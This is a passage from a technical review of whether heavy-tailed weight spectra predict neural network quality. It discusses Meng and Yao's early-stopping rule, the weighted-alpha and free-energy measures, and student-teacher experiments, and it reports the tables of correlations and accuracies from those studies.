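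The type depends on the layer and the batch size as well as on task difficulty. The deeper network's 384 by 192 matrix was light-tailed (LT) at every signal strength, even where the classes were almost indistinguishable. In the shallower network with eight equally distant classes, the first layer was heavy-tailed (HT) at weak signals with a batch size of 64, but both layers were LT at every signal strength with a batch size of 256. An LT layer can therefore belong to a network that has solved an easy task or to one that has learned almost nothing because its task was too hard.

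### Digits and photographs

Meng and Yao also trained LeNet, the reduced AlexNet and VGG11 on real images. With a batch size of 16, all three networks had LT spectra on the MNIST digits, with 99% test accuracy. On the CIFAR10 photographs, all three had HT spectra, with test accuracies of 64%, 76% and 81% respectively.

The detailed results are more mixed. For the 20 LeNet and reduced AlexNet layers per data set on which they tested their threshold, Meng and Yao give these labels:

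| Data | HT | BT | LT | Rank collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| CIFAR10 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

The data sets do differ, but only a fifth of the CIFAR10 layers are HT, and a quarter are LT. All the HT layers come from the two smallest batch sizes, 16 and 32. The summary lists VGG11 on CIFAR10 as HT, but in the detailed account it changes from BT to LT as batch size increases. The summary is most accurate for small batches.

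CIFAR10 is harder than MNIST, but its images also have three colour channels and much more varied content, so the inputs to each layer have a different covariance. The Gaussian experiments isolate difficulty much better than this comparison does.

In the first preprint of their paper, Meng and Yao attributed heavy tails to poor data, in which the classes are mixed up. In the revision, they attributed them to difficulty, which can come from noise or from complexity. A heavy tail indicates overfitting when the data are noisy, and extraction of useful features when the data are clean but complex, like photographs. These two cases have opposite consequences for test accuracy, and the spectrum doesn't show which one applies.

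### Stopping training early

This ambiguity matters for the rule Meng and Yao propose, which stops training when a layer's distance from the MP law has exceeded the threshold at three consecutive saved checkpoints. The rule needs no test data, so all labelled examples remain available for training. Meng and Yao justify stopping under both interpretations, since a heavy tail is either a warning of overfitting or a sign that the network has already learned enough.

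The table compares test accuracy when the first layer triggered the rule with test accuracy after all 248 passes. The signal strengths are distances between class means.

| Network and data | Pass at which the rule stops training | Accuracy then | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper network, eight Gaussian classes, distance 1.1 | 7 | 25.8% | 20.2% |
| Deeper network, eight Gaussian classes, distance 2.1 | 7 | 49.4% | 44.8% |
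| Shallower network, eight Gaussian classes, distance 2.2 | 5 | 48.3% | 50.1% |
| LeNet, CIFAR10, batch size 16 | 8 | 61.6% | 65.0% |
| LeNet, CIFAR10, batch size 32 | 10 | 57.9% | 64.6% |
| Reduced AlexNet, CIFAR10, batch size 16 | 3 | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| Reduced AlexNet, CIFAR10, batch size 64 | 5 | 71.6% | 77.9% |

The gain in the first row is substantial because guessing would give 12.5% accuracy and an ideal classifier about 31%. The fully trained network therefore lost much of what it had learned. When the Gaussian classes were far enough apart, the rule never stopped training early, and the fully trained networks reached over 99%.

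On photographs, the rule usually stops training too soon. LeNet loses 3.4 points of accuracy at a batch size of 16 and 6.6 points at 32. Meng and Yao recommend stopping more firmly once a second layer has crossed the threshold, but waiting for the second layer does not reliably help. At a batch size of 32, the second layer crosses at pass 60, when accuracy is 64.8%, slightly above its final value. At 16, it crosses at pass 24, when accuracy is 61.4%, well below its final value.

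The most dramatic cases come from the reduced AlexNet, where training broke down at batch sizes of 16 and 32 and accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. The rule would have stopped both runs long before, at accuracies of 69.1% and 72.2%. But it would also have stopped the run at a batch size of 64 after five passes, and that run never broke down. With the higher threshold constant of 0.6, the first crossings came at passes 28 and 188, around when the two breakdowns began. A breakdown this large should also show in the training loss, which can be monitored without test data.

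A crossing therefore shows that a layer has moved away from its random initialization. Whether more training will help depends on the data, so the rule works best when someone already suspects noisy labels or inputs.

### Ranking pretrained networks

Many people use networks that someone else trained, often without access to the data. In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) analysed hundreds of public models to find out whether the weights alone can show how good such a network is. Measures based on the size of the weights correlated well with reported test accuracy for well-trained models, but often could not separate well-trained models from poorly trained ones. Measures that use the power-law exponent α did better at both.

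The best-known of these measures is *weighted alpha*, the exponent α multiplied by the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue and averaged over layers. It depends on both the shape and the scale of the spectrum, so two layers with equally heavy tails can have different scores. With base-10 logarithms, for example, a layer with an α of 3 scores 3 if its largest eigenvalue is 10, and 6 if it is 100.

Wilson and colleagues recomputed the measures in 2026. They used the original weights of the ResNet, VGG and DenseNet image classifiers from the earlier study, and the weights that torchvision, a standard library of vision models, offered in May 2026. The table gives Spearman (rank) correlations with ImageNet accuracy. The last column shows the free energy, Wilson and colleagues' own measure, which should be lower for better models.

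| Image classifiers | Squared norm of weights | Weighted alpha | α | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet, VGG and DenseNet weights | −0.88 | −0.87 | +0.54 | +0.48 |
| 2026 convolutional networks without dropout | +0.54 | +0.53 | +0.58 | −0.71 |
| 2026 networks with dropout | −0.42 | −0.45 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| 2026 vision transformers | +0.17 | +0.07 | +0.77 | +0.14 |

On the original weights, weighted alpha predicts accuracy very well, with lower values in more accurate networks. But the squared norm, which ignores the shape of the spectrum, predicts it equally well. The exponent α correlates positively with accuracy. Heavier tails mean a smaller α, so the correlation would be negative if heavier tails went with higher accuracy. The success of weighted alpha on these models therefore seems to come mostly from the size of the weights.

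The relation also depends on how the networks were trained. On the 2026 weights of convolutional networks without dropout, the correlations of the norm and weighted alpha change sign, so a rule that held for the previous generation of models ranks these networks in the wrong order. Wilson and colleagues suggest that these weights, which developers have tuned carefully for accuracy, may be over-regularised in some sense.

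Ranking models from different families together can hide a relation that holds within each family, and the original study compared models within families. Among the original ResNets, α has the expected sign, with a correlation of −0.70, but among the VGG networks the correlation is +0.95. These figures are based on very few models. For the Wide ResNets in the 2026 set, every measure has a correlation of exactly 1 or −1 because there are only two models to rank.

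### The free-energy measure

Wilson and colleagues derive their measure from statistics instead of from observed tails. Their starting point is the marginal likelihood of the features Φ, the score from Hodgkinson and colleagues' model: the probability of the labels, averaged over all possible last layers. The free energy is its negative logarithm. Computing it normally requires the training data, but two steps remove this requirement:

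1. Assume that the last layer is W = Φ⁺Y, the smallest-norm exact fit to the labels. The features then enter the formula only through W and the labels Y.
2. Drop every term that depends only on the labels, since these terms are the same for all networks trained on the same data.

With m outputs, fewer than the number of features, the result is

F = (λ/2m)·tr(WᵀW) − (1/2m)·ln det(WᵀW) + ½·ln(2π/λ),

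where λ sets how small the weights should be before training. The first term penalises large weights. The second penalises eigenvalues near zero.

For comparisons between finished vision models, Wilson and colleagues choose the λ that minimises F for each model. This is λ = m/tr(WᵀW), the reciprocal of the average eigenvalue. The formula then simplifies to

F = constant + ½·ln(A/G),

where A is the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues and G their geometric mean. Four eigenvalues of 3 have A = G = 3 and add nothing to the constant. The eigenvalues 1, 1, 1 and 9 have the same arithmetic mean, but their geometric mean is 1.73, so they add 0.27.

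The measure is thus low when the last layer's eigenvalues are nearly equal, and a heavy tail raises it. The negative correlation of −0.71 means that the more accurate networks had more even spectra, which is consistent with the positive correlation for α in the same models. This result is surprising given the paper's title, *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*. Heavier tails also raise the measure under the HTMP law, the family of spectra that Wilson and colleagues fit to trained weights. With an aspect ratio of 0.5 and λ chosen as above, the amount added to the constant is 0.57 at κ = 1, 0.25 at κ = 4 and 0.15 for the MP law, which is the limit of large κ.

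Wilson and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Random weights follow the MP law but do not fit the training data, so the derivation does not apply to them. They write that, among weights that do fit the data, the free energy is lowest for those closest to the MP law. On this account, a trained spectrum is heavy-tailed because the task requires it, which would explain why harder tasks produce heavier tails. The best network would then be the one that fits the data while departing least from the MP law.

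For language models, Wilson and colleagues report correlations with accuracy of −0.66 for Pythia and −0.77 for Qwen3.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. They measure Pythia's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and Qwen3.5's on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects. Each correlation is based on six models. If the models were ordered at random, a correlation in the predicted direction at least as strong as Pythia's would occur about 9% of the time, and one at least as strong as Qwen3.5's about 5% of the time. Larger models in a family usually score higher, so ranking them by parameter count would probably predict accuracy at least as well. Wilson and colleagues also point out that the derivation does not justify comparing language models of different widths.

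The measure fails for two groups of vision models. One group uses *dropout* just before the last layer, switching off random units there during training. Wilson and colleagues suggest that this prevents the last layer from forming the correlations the measure relies on. The other group is vision transformers, where they suspect that dividing the network into features and a last layer is too crude. But language models are also transformers, and the same division seems to cause no trouble there. No one has directly tested either explanation.

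### An optimal heaviness

The free energy also leads to a prediction about overfitting. Wilson and colleagues state it in terms of the scale-based heaviness h = κ/β, or 2γ times the average eigenvalue. If κ is fixed and the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, the part of the free energy that depends on h is

λh/(4γ) − ½·ln h.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the optimal heaviness, h* = 2γ/λ. Values on either side of it raise the free energy.

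They tested this on ResNet50 networks trained for 200 passes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Both reached 99% training accuracy by pass 25. After that, h fell while κ stayed roughly constant. Test error was lowest when h reached h*, and the networks overfitted as h fell further. During training, the free energy correlated with test error at 0.984 on CIFAR-10 and 0.927 on CIFAR-100.

The choice of λ greatly weakens this evidence. Wilson and colleagues set λ to the reciprocal of the average eigenvalue at the pass where test error was lowest. At that pass, h = 2γ/λ by definition, so the measured heaviness must equal h*. The same holds for their more general formula, which allows a smallest eigenvalue above zero. If h drifts in one direction during training, the free energy falls before that pass and rises after it, just as the test error does. Free energy and test error should therefore correlate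 strongly whether or not heaviness is related to overfitting.

Wilson and colleagues list the need to tune λ afterwards as a limitation. When they instead computed λ from the current weights at each pass, which requires no test data, the correlation for vision models became very poor. The theory therefore can't yet be used to decide when to stop training. That would require predicting λ in advance, and they see a hint that this is possible in ResNet50, where the best λ is similar across comparable layers.

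For the Pythia models, both choices of λ work. The free energy of the last layer correlated with test loss at 0.986 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.965 in the 12-billion-parameter model. In these models, h stayed close to its optimum while κ rose. But test loss falls through most of training, so any quantity that changes steadily would also correlate with it. Other layers gave less consistent results. In the larger model, the free energy of most query and key matrices moved opposite to the test loss.

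### Heavy tails without good predictions

Heavy-tailed networks that predict badly are easy to produce. Wang and colleagues drew a student network's initial first-layer weights from the Cauchy distribution, so its spectrum was heavy-tailed before training. After training with SGD, the spectrum was still heavy-tailed, but the network's R² on new data was −0.48, which is worse than always guessing the average label (an R² of 0). The students with invariant bulks in the main experiment reached about 0.6.

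This example shows that a heavy-tailed spectrum does not guarantee good predictions. It is weaker evidence against the theory of Martin and Mahoney, who attribute the heavy tails of good networks to correlations that arise in training, not to a few very large entries.

Meng and Yao's Gaussian data provide a better counterexample because training itself creates the tail. In one run of the deeper network, with eight classes at a distance of 0.34, both reported layers ended up HT, but test accuracy was 13.1%, barely above the 12.5% expected from guessing.

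Wilson and colleagues also trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 images with randomly permuted labels, so the network could only memorize the training examples. The HTMP law still fitted a convolutional layer very well, which means that a good HTMP fit is not evidence of useful learning. The result is otherwise limited, because the HTMP family ranges from very heavy tails to shapes close to the MP law. They also note that the absolute value of the free energy did not distinguish the trained network from the untrained one.

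### When the tail contains the right directions

Wang and colleagues argue that a heavy tail helps if its eigenvectors match the directions that determine the labels. They tested this with a multiple-index ReLU teacher that has five directions and a student with 1,000 inputs and 2,500 hidden units, trained on 5,000 examples.

Wang and colleagues used *principal angles* to measure how well the student had learned the teacher's five directions, because a single overlap between two vectors cannot describe all five. Principal angles compare whole subspaces, here the one spanned by the teacher's five directions and the one spanned by the 100 leading eigenvectors of the student's weights. The first angle is the smallest between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest that remains among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. All five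 angles would be around 70° in an untrained network, and zero if the student's subspace fully contained the teacher's directions.

| Training method | Weight spectrum | Test error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD | Invariant bulk | 0.339 | −0.71 |
| SGD | One outlier | 0.108 | 0.45 |
| Adam | Heavy tail | 0.087 | 0.56 |
| Adam, second example | Heavy tail with five outliers | 0.017 | 0.92 |

In the first Adam run, the leading eigenvectors aligned much more closely with the teacher's directions than in the GD or SGD runs. A student needs at least five strong eigenvectors to represent the teacher's five directions separately, so a single outlier is not enough. A broad spectrum is useful for this kind of teacher in a way that it would not be for a single-index teacher.

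GD probably scores so poorly because of how the network is initialized. The untrained student already produces random outputs, with a variance about five times that of the labels, and lazy training may not fully remove them. The gap between GD and the other methods therefore overstates the benefit of learning the right directions.

The first Adam run also learned less than one would expect from its spectrum. About 73% of this teacher's variance is linear in the inputs, so the best linear function would have an R² of 0.73, well above the student's 0.56. Only the second Adam run clearly learned the nonlinear part. Its weight spectrum has five outliers beyond a heavy-tailed bulk, and Wang and colleagues report that the eigenvectors of these outliers align strongly with the teacher's five directions.

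Both Adam runs have heavy-tailed weights, but one student explains 56% of the variance and the other 92%. The positions and directions of the leading eigenvectors distinguish the two runs. This is the most useful information in the spectrum, and recording only "heavy tail" would omit it.

### Comparisons within one task

The claim that heavier-tailed spectra indicate better networks is best supported when the task and architecture stay the same and only the training method changes. In the student–teacher experiments with a single-index teacher, the heavy-tailed Adam run had the lowest test error of the four main runs. Meng and Yao's LeNet results on CIFAR10 show the same tendency. As the batch size falls from 256 to 16, one layer changes from LT to BT and the other from BT to HT, while the final accuracy rises from 60.5% to 65.0%. Across tasks the relation is reversed, and the networks with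 heavier-tailed spectra are less accurate.

The tendency has a limit. In the reduced AlexNet, accuracy rises from 75.9% at a batch size of 256 to 77.9% at 64, as one of its layers changes from LT to BT. But at a batch size of 32, the layers are HT and rank-collapsed, and accuracy is 10%. On MNIST, all the LeNet runs reach about 99% whatever their type, so there is little variation in accuracy to predict from the spectrum.

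Smaller batches also mean more and noisier training steps, which could improve accuracy even if the tail had no effect. Testing whether the tail itself matters would require changing it while keeping everything else the same. Pang and colleagues come closest with HTMuon, which produced heavier tails and lower perplexity than Muon. But HTMuon also gives less weight to noisy directions in each update, which alone could explain the lower perplexity. They claim a strong link between heavier tails and quality only "within a reasonable range", and nobody has yet determined that range in advance for a new task.
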